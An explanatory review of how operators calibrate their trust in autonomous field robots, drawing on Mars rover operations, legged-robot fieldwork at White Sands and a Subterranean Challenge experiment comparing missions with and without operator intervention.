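# How operators calibrate trust in autonomous field robots, and how testing can check it

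## What does it mean for trust in a field robot to be well calibrated?

An operator's trust in a field robot is well calibrated when the operator expects the robot to succeed about as often as it actually does. Field robots work outdoors or in unprepared places such as caves. They include planetary rovers, submersibles that survey under sea ice, and the tracked machines that rescue services send into collapsed buildings. Operators supervise these robots, usually from a distance, and have to decide how much to leave to the machine. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with technology, treat this decision as a problem of trust.

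Operators can keep more or less control over a robot. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the options that one leading team built for the Subterranean Challenge, a competition where teams sent groups of robots into unknown tunnels and caves to find objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins. In teleoperation, the operator drives the robot directly. In waypoint navigation, the operator picks points on a map and the robot drives itself between them. In directed autonomy, the robots explore by themselves while the operator assigns tasks or marks priority regions, and software chooses the best-placed robot for each task. In full autonomy, the operator gives no input. The team found directed autonomy the most effective during the competition. In any mode, an operator action that overrides or redirects the robot's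 own choice counts as an intervention.

Much of the theory of trust in machines comes from factories, cockpits and process plants, but field robots work under different conditions that affect calibration. A factory machine repeats one job thousands of times, so its operators soon have a long record of its performance. A rover team has a few missions, often only one, and the ground changes from one drive to the next. Communication is slow or absent. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, seawater blocks most radio, and the robots in the Subterranean Challenge had to drop relay nodes to stay in contact. A failure can also mean losing the robot, as on Mars, where nobody can retrieve it.

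Field robots have often failed. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, cite a 2005 review by Carlson and Murphy that found ground robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures and that repairs could take hours or days. At eight hours' use a day, that is a failure every one to three working days. The figure describes hardware more than twenty years old and should not be applied to current robots, but it explains why early researchers did not assume that robots were reliable.

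### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help with the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Many later researchers use this definition. The paper also reviews older ones, including one from 1985 that ties trust to the subjective probability a person gives to future events. That version is the easiest to test on a field robot. In this narrower sense, trust is the operator's expectation that the robot will do a given task under given conditions, when failure would cause some loss.

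Reliance is the operator's behaviour, either leaving the robot to act or taking over. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Conversely, Ososky and colleagues describe a soldier who might always send a robot to deal with a bomb, however good the soldier is at disarming bombs, because the alternative is to risk a life. Someone who watched only the soldier's behaviour would see complete reliance but could learn very little about what the soldier expected of the robot.

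A robot's trustworthiness is its capability to do the task under given conditions. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) stress in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people can trust a machine that is not trustworthy and may never trust one that is.

Bad reliance on automation is commonly called misuse or disuse, terms defined in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and it leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.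 Overtrust and undertrust are expectations rather than behaviors. An operator who overtrusts a robot expects more of it than its performance supports, and one who undertrusts it expects less. (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust".) Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but the example of the soldier with the bomb shows that neither has to.

The goal is therefore accurate trust, not high trust. More trust would not have helped the crew of the Royal Majesty. Ososky and colleagues also argue that people should give a robot the parts of a job that it does better or more safely than they do, and keep the parts it does badly. On this view, a robot can be quite unreliable and still useful if its limits are predictable. For example, if a rover gets across sand 4 times in 10, an operator who knows this can plan a route around the sand, while one who expects 9 in 10 will sooner or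 later leave the rover stuck.

Well-calibrated trust also depends on the task and its conditions. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it distinguishes between the parts and modes of a system, and temporally specific when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) describe a semi-autonomous vehicle trained on plenty of highway data but little city data. No single level of trust suits it on both kinds of road. Sanneman and Shah would still give users an overall figure, such as the distance between failures, as a starting point for situations that nobody has met yet.

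A single overall estimate of trustworthiness can't be adjusted for one aspect of a system separately from the others. According to *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for calibrating users' trust in an AI system while they work with it, benchmark performance is the obvious starting value for such an estimate. But if a user then reports that one aspect of the system is sound and another weak, only the total can change. A rover team that uses one estimate for the whole rover will have the same problem after the rover performs badly on sand.

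### Ratings, takeovers and probabilities

Researchers can measure how much an operator trusts a robot by asking for a rating, watching when the operator takes over, or asking for a probability. Ratings are the most common. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users of explainable AI, criticizes much empirical work for still treating trust as a single overall self-report, although calibration relates trust to capability and changes as people learn.

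The scores are also hard to interpret. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what scores on one questionnaire mean. They showed 711 people short videos about police use of facial recognition, and showed 227 others short videos about paying by face. Each person rated nine items on a five-point scale and then picked one of seven phrases, from "I trust it completely" down to "I completely do not trust it". In the smaller study, the scores for several neighbouring phrases did not differ reliably, so the researchers merged the seven phrases into four. They warn that scores depend on context and are hard to compare across studies. They also read the top answer as a possible sign of overtrust, so the highest score may not be the best.

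These respondents were members of the public who had seen the system only on video. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust exists only where a person perceives risk, which is another reason not to apply such scores to an operator who could lose a rover.

Takeovers look more objective because an operator either intervenes or does not, but people intervene for many reasons. Robinson and colleagues found that operators in their search missions set waypoints both to get robots through error-prone spaces and to send them first to areas likely to hold more objects. Only the first reason suggests doubt about the robot.

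In *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process* (undated), Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn measured trust with both a questionnaire and minutes of manual driving. Eleven people supervised a vehicle in a simulated relief mission and could switch between supervising it and driving it themselves. They needed a driving licence but no experience with robots. A hidden human driver played the robot. Participants filled in the 12-item questionnaire, scored from 12 to 84, before and after the mission. When they tried to hand control back too early, the system rejected the request, and some of them learned to keep driving until the road was straight. Minutes of manual driving therefore reflected the handover rule as well as the participants' opinion of the robot.

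Sanneman and Shah recommend using a questionnaire together with a behavioural measure. This is sensible because each catches things the other misses, but neither produces a number that a team can compare directly with a success rate. Nobody can say whether a score of 60 out of 84 is too much trust in a robot that succeeds 70% of the time. A stated probability allows a direct comparison. If an operator gives a 90% chance of success on each of a series of drives and the robot completes 70% of them, the operator overtrusts it by 20 percentage points.

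The question must specify what counts as success, over what ground and within what time, and the operator must answer it before the drive begins. The team also needs a rule for handling drives in which the operator takes over, because nobody learns whether the robot would have succeeded alone. If operators take over mainly on difficult ground, leaving those drives out will make the robot look better than it is.

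### Calibration and discrimination in one example

Suppose an operator watches a rover attempt 20 traverses, each a drive from one marked point to another, and gives a 90% chance of success before each one. The rover completes 14. The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

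Each of the 14 successes adds 0.01 to this operator's total, and each of the 6 failures adds 0.81. The total is 5.0 and the average is 0.25, so the operator did no better than a person who said 50% every time. If the operator had said 70% each time, the average would have been 0.21. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, because the stated chance equals the success rate, but it is of little use for planning because it doesn't help the operator choose between routes.

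Now suppose that 10 of the traverses were on firm ground and 10 on sand, and the rover completed all 10 on firm ground but only 4 on sand. An operator who had said 100% for firm ground and 40% for sand would have scored 0.12. The overall success rate and the average forecast are both still 70%. The improvement comes from discrimination, the operator's ability to tell the conditions in which the robot succeeds from those in which it fails. Lee and See call nearly the same thing resolution, and they consider it poor when large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in trust.

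The Brier score can be split into three parts to show both calibration and discrimination. The first part is 0.21, the success rate times the failure rate (0.7 × 0.3), which does not depend on the operator. The other two come from grouping the traverses by the probability the operator gave. Miscalibration adds the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual success rate. Discrimination subtracts the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall 70%.

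| Stated chance, firm ground | Stated chance, sand | Added for miscalibration | Subtracted for discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 40% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The operator who says 100% on firm ground and 80% on sand badly overtrusts the rover on sand, but still scores slightly better than the one who says 70% throughout, because the higher number at least goes with the easier ground. The flat 70% is 30 points too low on firm ground and 30 points too high on sand, so the undertrust and overtrust cancel in the average. A team that checks calibration only across all its drives can therefore find no error even when its estimates are wrong for every kind of terrain.

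Jacovi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They imagine a classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. A user who knows the pattern can tell which answers to accept, although the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

The figures of 100% and 40% are the best possible only in hindsight, and ten traverses on each surface are far too few to estimate the true rates precisely. The Brier score also gives every traverse equal weight, so a failure that causes an hour's delay counts the same as one that destroys the rover. A team has to account for the severity of failures separately.

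### When the number is right for the wrong reason

Some researchers object that a match between trust and performance is not enough. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the machine can do would change the trust. Their example is a polished user interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but the interface does not make the model accurate. Someone who trusts the model because of its interface may be right, but the trust is still unwarranted. They point to a medical case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

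In the rover example, suppose the operator puts the rover's chance of success at 70% because the control software looks professional. If the rover succeeds 14 times in 20, the estimate is perfectly calibrated. Then a wheel motor wears out and the success rate falls to 40%. Nothing on the screen changes, so the operator still says 70%.

Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring trust, changing the machine's real performance, and measuring trust again. A rover team could disable a sensor during trials, leave the display unchanged, let the operator watch more drives, and then ask for new probabilities. Experiments on what changes trust use a similar method.

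In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) applies the idea of calibration to reliance, and says that people's reliance on a system should be caused by the objective properties that make it worthy of trust. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, philosophers speak of well-grounded trust where psychologists speak of calibrated trust, and also require that the trust be justified.

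The objection is a good one for field robots in particular, because both the robot and the ground change. If they stayed the same, an accurate expectation would be useful wherever it came from. But the causal condition cannot replace calibration, because it requires only that trust would respond to a change in capability, without specifying how much. If an operator's expectation slips from 95% to 90% while the rover's success rate drops from 70% to 20%, the operator's trust is partly warranted and badly wrong. A team needs the operator's probabilities to match the results, and some evidence that they would fall if the robot got worse.

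Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept the causal definition but raise a different doubt. They argue that calibration assumes somebody can establish the right answer, the standard of judgement doesn't change, and the goals and options are fixed in advance. They think calibration suits well-defined problems but has been applied too far beyond them. A traverse is fairly well defined because it has a start, an end and a result that two observers would agree on. The choice of where to send the rover often isn't, because it depends on what the team hopes to find and how much risk the mission can bear. The rover's success rate is one input to that choice, and an operator can judge it correctly while the team is still undecided about the rest.

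## How do experienced teams come to believe what a robot can do?

Experienced teams learn what a robot can do from its design, its tests, its past runs and one another. They usually allow it harder tasks only after it has managed easier ones. Mars rover operations are a good setting for studying this because people have to agree on what the rover can manage before every drive. Two sets of interviews, one with rover staff and one with people from space-robotics companies, describe how such teams plan and decide. Neither reports how likely operators said success was, so the interviews help explain where their beliefs come from but can't show how accurate those beliefs are.

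### Design knowledge and first tests

Before a rover is deployed, its operators learn what it should be able to do from designers' calculations of the slopes and rocks it can handle, and from engineers' tests of those calculations on Earth. *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* (Astronomy, 2021) describes a full-scale model of Perseverance, the rover that landed in 2021, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that operates the Mars rovers. Drivers can try out manoeuvres with the model in an outdoor yard of dirt and rocks. The yard is a small analogue site, a place on Earth that resembles the place of deployment.

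The test yard only partly resembles Mars. Martian gravity is about 38% of Earth's, and the soils differ. Wilson, Nachon and colleagues (2026), in *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)*, point out that small changes in grain size, moisture or packing can greatly change how the ground responds to a wheel or leg. Sand often looks the same all over, so pictures may not show which parts are safe. If the model rover crosses the yard, the team has good reason to expect success on that soil but much less reason to expect it on a Martian dune.

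After a landing, the drivers wait while engineers test the instruments and scientists collect their first data. The early drives then begin to establish the rover's operating envelope, the range of terrain, weather, tasks and faults within which the team has seen it work.

Companies that build space robots also start cautiously. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals. Several planned to run new robots at low autonomy until they had tested them enough in space. One expected a first mission to rely heavily on human control and to supply the data for more autonomous software later. A team can learn from such a mission how the hardware and the environment behave, but not how often the software would have succeeded, unless the software also records what it would have done at each step and somebody checks those choices.

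### How a Mars plan is built, checked and sent

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, describe three stages of planning for a Mars rover. The strategic plan sets goals for the next two to three months, based on the rover's general capabilities, such as how far it can drive in a day. The long-term plan covers the next three to five sols (Martian days). The team fixes the exact activities only in the tactical stage, when it has the rover's latest data, and this plan often covers a single sol.

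The team therefore needs different information about the rover at each stage of planning. An average daily distance is enough for a plan that covers months, because good and bad days partly cancel out. For tomorrow's drive, the team needs to know about the particular slope and soil the rover will cross. Engineers run simulations and tell the scientists which observations are feasible and how many will fit. The two groups compare options on timelines until they agree, and then the engineers translate the plan into commands and send them. Under normal conditions, the rover departs little from the plan.

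At least two or three drivers, called Rover Planners, work on each rover. One builds the sequence of moves and another advises. They make a 3D model of the terrain from the rover's navigation images and simulate the drive on it, up to 20 times if the moves are complicated. Several meetings and checks follow. Heather Justice, a Perseverance driver, told Astronomy that the drivers have to work out whether they can reach the scientists' target and how to do it safely.

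Twenty simulated drives are much weaker evidence than 20 real ones. They can share the same assumptions about the soil, and if the real sand is softer than the model assumes, all 20 will be wrong in the same direction. But a simulation produces a prediction that the team can compare with what the rover did once the data arrive. Over hundreds of sols, this could teach drivers where their model is reliable. A record of which drives were approved is less useful, because drivers might approve both a drive they think has a 99% chance of success and one they put at 90%.

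Because of the radio delay, rover drivers also have to decide in advance. Chan and colleagues note that a person in an autonomous car can take control at any time, but a spacecraft can't get confirmation from Earth in real time. The drivers therefore exercise most of their control through the plan.

Mistakes are also expensive. Scott Maxwell, who drove the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, told Astronomy that one error that ruins a sol could cancel out roughly $4 million in value, as much as someone earning $100,000 a year makes in 40 years. So a team has good reason to avoid even a drive that would probably succeed.

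### What colleagues pass on

No operator sees every drive. New operators train for months and shadow senior ones before they take part, so much of what they believe about the rover initially comes from other people's experience.

Chan and colleagues studied how knowledge moves through these teams by interviewing ten people for about ten hours in total. All ten had worked on Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and six had also worked on Perseverance. Nine came from JPL, and seven were veterans of Mars missions. The researchers coded the transcripts and kept only patterns that recurred in several people's experiences.

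They found 14 functions that people perform during planning and sorted them into three groups. About 40% of the quotations concerned "Bridge Builders", who help scientists and engineers understand each other. Another 31% concerned "Efficiency Optimizers", who keep the team to its deadlines and priorities, and 28% concerned "Corporate Knowledge Gluers", who fill knowledge gaps for colleagues who are new or have been away.

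This last group is the most relevant to beliefs about the rover. Its members pass on late news of the rover's condition, which may rule out an activity the scientists were counting on. They also explain the risks and drawbacks of each option. The missions created some of the coordinating posts only months after operations began, when staff saw the need for them.

Sharing experience this way is efficient when the rover may drive only once a sol, but it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. This is an inference that the interviews did not test. Five colleagues who agree that the rover handles a certain slope badly may have seen five bad drives, or they may all have heard about the same one. The number of separate drives is therefore a better measure of the team's evidence than the number of people who agree.

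The interviews were about coordination between people, and the researchers did not measure trust in the rover, although the paper's subtitle mentions "operational trust". They argue that operators will trust an autonomous system more if it analyses risks accurately and communicates them clearly. This is a reasonable design proposal, but they did not test it.

Their clearest finding about autonomy is that scientists decide what they want gradually, through repeated discussion as new data arrive. Much research on automatic planning assumes instead that they can state it fully at the start. This affects trust because nobody can sensibly estimate a robot's chance of success until the team has decided what the robot should do.

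### From typed commands to AutoNav

With Perseverance's automatic navigation system, AutoNav, the drivers specify a destination, and the rover takes its own images, looks for hazards and chooses a safe path. This is closer to waypoint navigation than to full autonomy, because people still decide where the rover goes.

Earlier rovers had versions of AutoNav, but drivers used them for only a small part of the distance. *Autonomous Robotics Is Driving Perseverance Rover's Progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives the previous record for automatic driving as 2.4 kilometres, set by Opportunity over its 14-year life. That was roughly 5% of the about 45 kilometres Opportunity drove in all. Justice recalled that Opportunity's drivers built much of each sequence by hand and typed out individual drive commands. Perseverance's drivers can instead point to places on a picture of the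 terrain, and the software generates commands for them to review.

In August 2021, six months after Perseverance landed, Justice said that drivers would be able to pick a distant point and let the rover use AutoNav to find the safest way there. Verma and colleagues report that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year, which is nearly two Earth years. The longest distance the rover drove without human review was 699.9 metres.

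The rise from about 5% to 88% is a large change in reliance, but it doesn't measure a change in trust. Automatic driving was slow on the older rovers because they had to stop to process images, whereas Perseverance can process them while it moves. A driver who fully expected Opportunity's software to keep the rover safe might still have typed the commands by hand to get further that day.

The 88% figure is the share of the distance for which AutoNav evaluated the ground, not a success rate. People had chosen the destinations.

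### Cost, acceptance and a sense of control

A team may also withhold autonomy that it believes would work. The five people Smith and colleagues interviewed in November 2023 each came from a different company and had about 5 to 25 years of experience. Most were engineers who had moved into project management or executive posts, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how companies choose a level of autonomy than of how operators judge a robot during a mission.

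The interviewees repeatedly raised cost, but they disagreed about whether autonomy was worth it. One compared developing autonomy to spending $100 to save a nickel, while another, who worked on satellite servicing, expected early investment to pay off heavily later. Several thought autonomy was worth the money only if many missions would use it. A manager could therefore reject autonomous software for a single mission without doubting its reliability.

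Some interviewees also spoke of resistance to new technology. One described colleagues who were used to human involvement and wanted to feel that they could take back control, even where this did nothing for safety. One company let people abort an operation because this increased trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. Another interviewee had given astronauts an unnecessary role in the robot's operation so that they would feel involved in the mission.

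The interviewees saw overtrust as a problem as well as undertrust. One thought that many people in the space industry had "a false sense of security" about autonomy. Five interviews are too few to establish how common these attitudes are, but they show why an observer shouldn't infer a team's trust from the level of autonomy it selects. Two companies that expect the same chance of success could choose different levels because one has a larger budget or more nervous customers.

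### When scientists work with a legged robot

Teams form beliefs about a robot's judgement differently from beliefs about its mobility. Wilson and colleagues worked with a four-legged robot that measures soil strength as it walks by sensing how the ground resists its feet. At White Sands National Park in New Mexico, where gypsum dunes stand in for Martian ones, they tested whether the robot's software could also help geoscientists decide where to measure next.

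Each scientist chose a line across the dunes and some initial places to measure. The hypothesis was that the ground would get stronger from the sheltered face of one dune, across the flat ground, to the next dune. After the first measurements, the software suggested more places, and the scientist accepted a suggestion or chose somewhere else. Cognitive scientists asked them on the spot to explain their choices.

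The researchers had modelled the software on how experts sample. Experts first spread out their measurements to gather information, and later return to places where the results disagree with the hypothesis. In the team's simulations and field studies, models of these two aims predicted more than 90% of the places scientists chose.

At White Sands, three geoscientists each went through two to four rounds of suggestions. They accepted a suggestion in 6 of the 9 rounds (67%, although the paper gives 70%). They never chose the place that the software scored highest for either aim. They preferred compromises between the two aims and changed the balance as data came in.

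These figures measure acceptance, which can differ from trust. Wilson and colleagues recognise that a scientist may accept a location for a different reason from the one the robot gives, or may share the robot's aim and still reject the location. A poor suggestion would also have wasted little more than the time for a measurement, whereas a bad drive on Mars can mean losing the rover. Nine rounds with three people are too few to estimate how often other scientists would accept the robot's suggestions.

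The same team's work on Mount Hood in Oregon, where the software also explained its suggestions, shows how a user can learn where a robot's judgement fails. The software had learned from experts on ground that changed smoothly, where a measurement is about equally useful anywhere along the line. Mount Hood had patches of ice with abrupt edges, and the geoscientist wanted most of the measurements near those edges. The explanations helped to expose this mismatch. A count of rejected suggestions would have shown only that something was wrong, but the explanations also indicated the kind of ground on which to expect trouble, and knowing that improves discrimination.

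*Robot-Assisted Exploration Decisions during a Planetary Analog Field Science Campaign* (Rankin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports related fieldwork by an overlapping group at White Sands in August 2025. According to *Teaching Robots to Walk on Mars From the Sand of New Mexico* (2025), the group spent five days there that month on scenarios involving astronauts, robots and scientists at mission control.

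Rankin told Aerospace America that three scientists marked zones of interest for the robot to explore. Its software could then suggest route changes based on how stiff the ground was under its legs. He said that letting scientists specify goals had worked and that the robot's measurements helped them decide where to collect more data. These are claims about usefulness, and his account includes no trust rating or count of accepted suggestions, so it doesn't show how much the scientists trusted the robot. The 6 acceptances in 9 rounds come from the paper by Wilson and colleagues, not from Rankin's account.

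### How experience can mislead

A team learns directly only from the runs it allows. Rover drivers look for safe routes and may decide there are none, which is good practice but leaves gaps in the record. Suppose a rover has completed 194 of 195 drives on firm ground but only 2 of 5 on sand. Its overall success rate is 98%, and an operator who remembers only that figure will badly overtrust the rover on sand.

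Avoidance can also produce undertrust. Suppose 100 teams each have a robot that would succeed on sand 70% of the time, and each team tries sand once. About 30 see a failure, conclude that the robot can't cross sand and stop trying, so they never collect the evidence that would correct them. The other 70 continue and eventually learn the true rate. If the teams that stopped put the chance of success at zero, the average belief across all 100 teams is 49%, even though every team recorded what it saw accurately.

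Researchers who study learning in organisations call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Field teams do select their ground. The rover drivers did, and Robinson and colleagues found that operators in the Subterranean Challenge set waypoints to get robots through spaces where the robots were prone to errors. Those operators therefore had less chance to see what the robots would have done there alone. The claim that such selection distorts what experienced operators believe is an inference, because none of these studies compared operators' estimates for avoided ground with trials on it.

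Vivid failures may distort beliefs as well. Tversky and Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. A rover stuck in sand is much easier to remember than 50 uneventful drives, so rover drivers could plausibly overestimate how often rovers get stuck. The evidence for this effect comes from general psychology, though, because the interviewers did not compare what space teams remembered with the logs.

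A strong reaction to a failure can still be reasonable. If getting stuck could end the mission, a team may be right to avoid sand even when the risk is 1%. But it would be a mistake to start believing the risk is 20%, because that belief would distort later choices, such as whether a long detour is worth the time. One well-understood failure can teach a team more than many successes. If engineers trace a stuck wheel to a thin crust over loose sand, drivers know what to look for. Without that explanation, they may avoid all sand or watch for the wrong signs.

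Software changes can also make an operator's accurate memory of a robot out of date. Perseverance's drivers use different tools from those Opportunity's drivers used, and Wilson and colleagues used a refined version of their suggestion system at Mount Hood. We can again only infer whether operators adjust their expectations quickly enough after such changes, because neither example included a measure of trust before and after.

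Part of a rover's record usually still applies after an update. New path-planning software doesn't change the wheels or motors, so past drives still show which slopes the rover can climb, but no longer how well it avoids rocks. If the team logs the software version for each drive, it can keep the results that still apply and treat the rest as evidence about the earlier version.

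## Do skilled operators take over too often?

Skilled operators sometimes take over when their robots would have managed alone, but the best field evidence doesn't show that this lowers the score. Robinson and colleagues ran search missions in pairs on the same course, first with an operator who could intervene freely and then with the same operator mostly watching. The operators said afterward that they had underrated the robots. But in all six pairs, the robots found at least as many objects within the time limit with an operator's help as they did alone.

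The robots and software came from Team CSIRO Data61, which was led by Australia's national science agency and tied for the top score in the final of the Subterranean Challenge. Each team could have only one supervisor at its base station. *CERBERUS* (2022), a paper about a rival team's robots, describes this rule as a way to minimise human intervention.

### From four cave runs to twelve paired missions

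The researchers started with the logs of four 60-minute runs that the team staged in Queensland caves after COVID-19 forced the organisers to cancel the official cave event. Over the four hours, the operator drove robots directly for less than nine minutes, always to send them to new areas. The team correctly reported 16 of 44 objects, 4 in each run. The ground robots detected 14 of those 16, and the operator identified the other 2 by inspecting the map. Because the operator drove so little, the researchers thought the robots might be able to do the job alone.

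They tested this with twelve 30-minute missions over three days at a site in Brisbane. Each course contained 16 objects spread over ramps, stairs, loose ground, tunnels and dead ends, and the layout changed every day. Most missions used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot, but missions 3 and 4 added a second Spot. Each of the two operators had led about 50 earlier runs and assisted in about 50 more.

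In the odd-numbered missions, the operator could drive a robot, change its waypoints or send it to a different area at any time. Directed autonomy took up 70% of mission time and full autonomy 12%, and the operators drove robots directly for about two minutes per mission. In the even-numbered missions, the operator launched the robots and could then only confirm or reject the objects they reported, even when a robot headed for ground that the operator expected to give it trouble. Safety pilots followed the robots in all missions, ready to press an emergency stop if a robot was about to damage something or hurt someone.

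Later papers sometimes overstate what this experiment compared. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human-UGV Casualty Evacuation* (2026) cites it as showing that directed autonomy beat full autonomy across 16 missions. The comparison included only 12 missions, and the operators who could intervene were free to use any mode.

### Where the operators' advantage came from

The teams found 90 of the 96 objects when an operator was free to intervene. Robinson and colleagues report 81 without intervention, but their run tables list only 79 found within the 30-minute limit. The difference is two objects in mission 8, which they say came too late to score. One was a rope that a robot detected 31 seconds before the limit and the operator reviewed 43 seconds after the limit. The other was a helmet that a robot detected after the limit.

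The run tables also give the time of each detection, so it is possible to see how the pairs stood at half-time.

| Missions (with / without intervention) | Operator | 15 minutes, with | 15 minutes, without | 30 minutes, with | 30 minutes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 1 | 13 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 / 4 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 / 6 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 / 8 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
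| 9 / 10 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 / 12 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 57 | 49 | 90 | 79 |

In three pairs of missions, the teams found the same number of objects with and without intervention. Missions 5 and 6 account for 7 of the 11 objects in the final gap. The team had added an obstacle to the course for those two missions, which left only a narrow passage to the section beyond. In mission 6, one robot got through, but according to the operator, the software then generated no task that would make it continue. He thought a little direct driving or a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. In the other five pairs, the teams found 76 of 80 objects with intervention and 72 without.

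The passage doesn't fully explain the result, because missions 7 and 8 used the same course. The robots found 14 objects on their own in mission 8, twice as many as in mission 6. If they had done as well in mission 6, the overall gap would have been 4 objects instead of 11. Six pairs are therefore enough to show that a takeover can sometimes rescue a mission, but not to show how often a team should expect to need one.

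The benefit of intervention was more consistent at half-time. After 15 minutes, the operators were ahead in four of the six pairs, and the robots then caught up in two of those. In missions 1 and 2, both runs ended with 15 objects, but the robots detected the fifteenth almost nine minutes earlier when the operator could intervene. Operators often saved time, but this usually didn't change the final count because half an hour was long enough. The same interventions would matter more in a shorter search, or in a real one where a survivor is running out of air.

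Intervention also helped the robots cover about 11% more ground, 17,714 square metres against 15,937. The safety results are much weaker evidence. Robinson and colleagues report one emergency stop per 563 robot-minutes with intervention and one per 371 without, but these figures match 60-minute missions, and the nineteen robots ran for only 30 minutes in each condition. Excluding time spent stopped, that gives about 278 and 181 robot-minutes per stop. The ratio is about the same either way, but it comes from only two stops with intervention and three without. Five stops can't be split more evenly than that, so the result is no evidence that operators made the robots safer.

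Some of the gap in the number of objects may have nothing to do with driving. An operator who was free to intervene could also correct an object's label or position, but the rules for the other missions forbade this. The operator in mission 1 thought he had scored at least one point this way. In mission 4, the operator noticed in a camera image an object that the robots' detector had missed, and the robots finished that mission three objects behind. The experiment therefore compares a team that had several kinds of human help with one that had almost none, so the difference does not measure the value of taking over the driving alone.

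### What intervention costs

Operators took longer to review and submit the robots' detections when they were also directing the robots. On average, they reviewed a detection after 1 minute 43 seconds, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds in the missions without intervention. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it for scoring, compared with 31 seconds. The delay caused by directing the robots may be smaller than these differences, because each operator had already searched the course once before he supervised the robots without intervening, and may have recognised the objects.

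The operators also rated the missions with intervention as significantly more demanding and more hurried. One said he couldn't do anything else while he was holding the joystick. If one robot needed help through a door and another needed help up a hill, he had to choose which one to help.

A takeover can also cause the damage that the operator is trying to prevent. One operator described an earlier cave run, outside the experiment, in which the team lost confidence in the autonomy, took manual control, and rolled the robots over, damaging them. This is an example of undertrust leading to disuse, although it comes from an interview and the paper includes no log of what the robots would have done. The operator added that the autonomy had since improved enough for operators to trust it.

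Operators didn't always know why they had intervened. After mission 5, the operator said he had felt more need to step in than the day before. He said this might have been because the course was harder or because robot troubles had put him in a bad mood. Yet intervention appeared to help most in that mission, so a takeover can be useful even when the operator's motive is doubtful.

### What operators learned by watching

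In the missions without intervention, the operators had to let the robots try difficult spots, and could then compare the result with their own run on the same course. They rarely get such evidence in normal work.

Both of them said afterwards that they had underrated the robots. After mission 8, the operator said the run had reinforced the lesson to "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". After mission 10, the other operator called the robots "more capable than I gave them credit for" and said that he might rely on them more. The operator of mission 8 also thought that new operators should start by watching the robots work alone. (The paper swaps its labels for the two operators between the run tables and the quotations, so the mission numbers are the safer way to tell who said what.)

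Their enthusiasm partly reflects which runs they saw. The operator who wanted to leave the robots alone had watched them find 13, 14 and 16 objects by themselves. The other had watched the run in which they found only 7, and said afterwards that the narrow passages "really seemed to require operator input". He still trusted the robots more by mission 10, but he said the system wasn't reliable enough yet. He described an area of rocks where a Spot would almost certainly have fallen. The robots had stayed out of it in that mission, but he thought this was luck, because their sensors couldn't detect the gaps between the rocks where a foot might get stuck.

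The praise didn't always match the scores either. After mission 4, the operator said that the autonomy worked very well and needed little intervention, although the robots had found 13 objects, compared with the 16 he had found with them. He may have been judging how sensibly they divided up the course, but a team that used his remark to set its expectations would miss the difference in objects found.

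The advice to intervene less therefore applies best on ground where the robots have already done well alone, and when they have time to recover from a poor choice. The Brisbane courses also favoured the robots because the team had placed the radio relay nodes in advance, a job operators otherwise have to start themselves, and because safety pilots were there to prevent serious damage. In a collapsed mine with no pilots, an operator who lets a robot attempt a doubtful slope might lose it.

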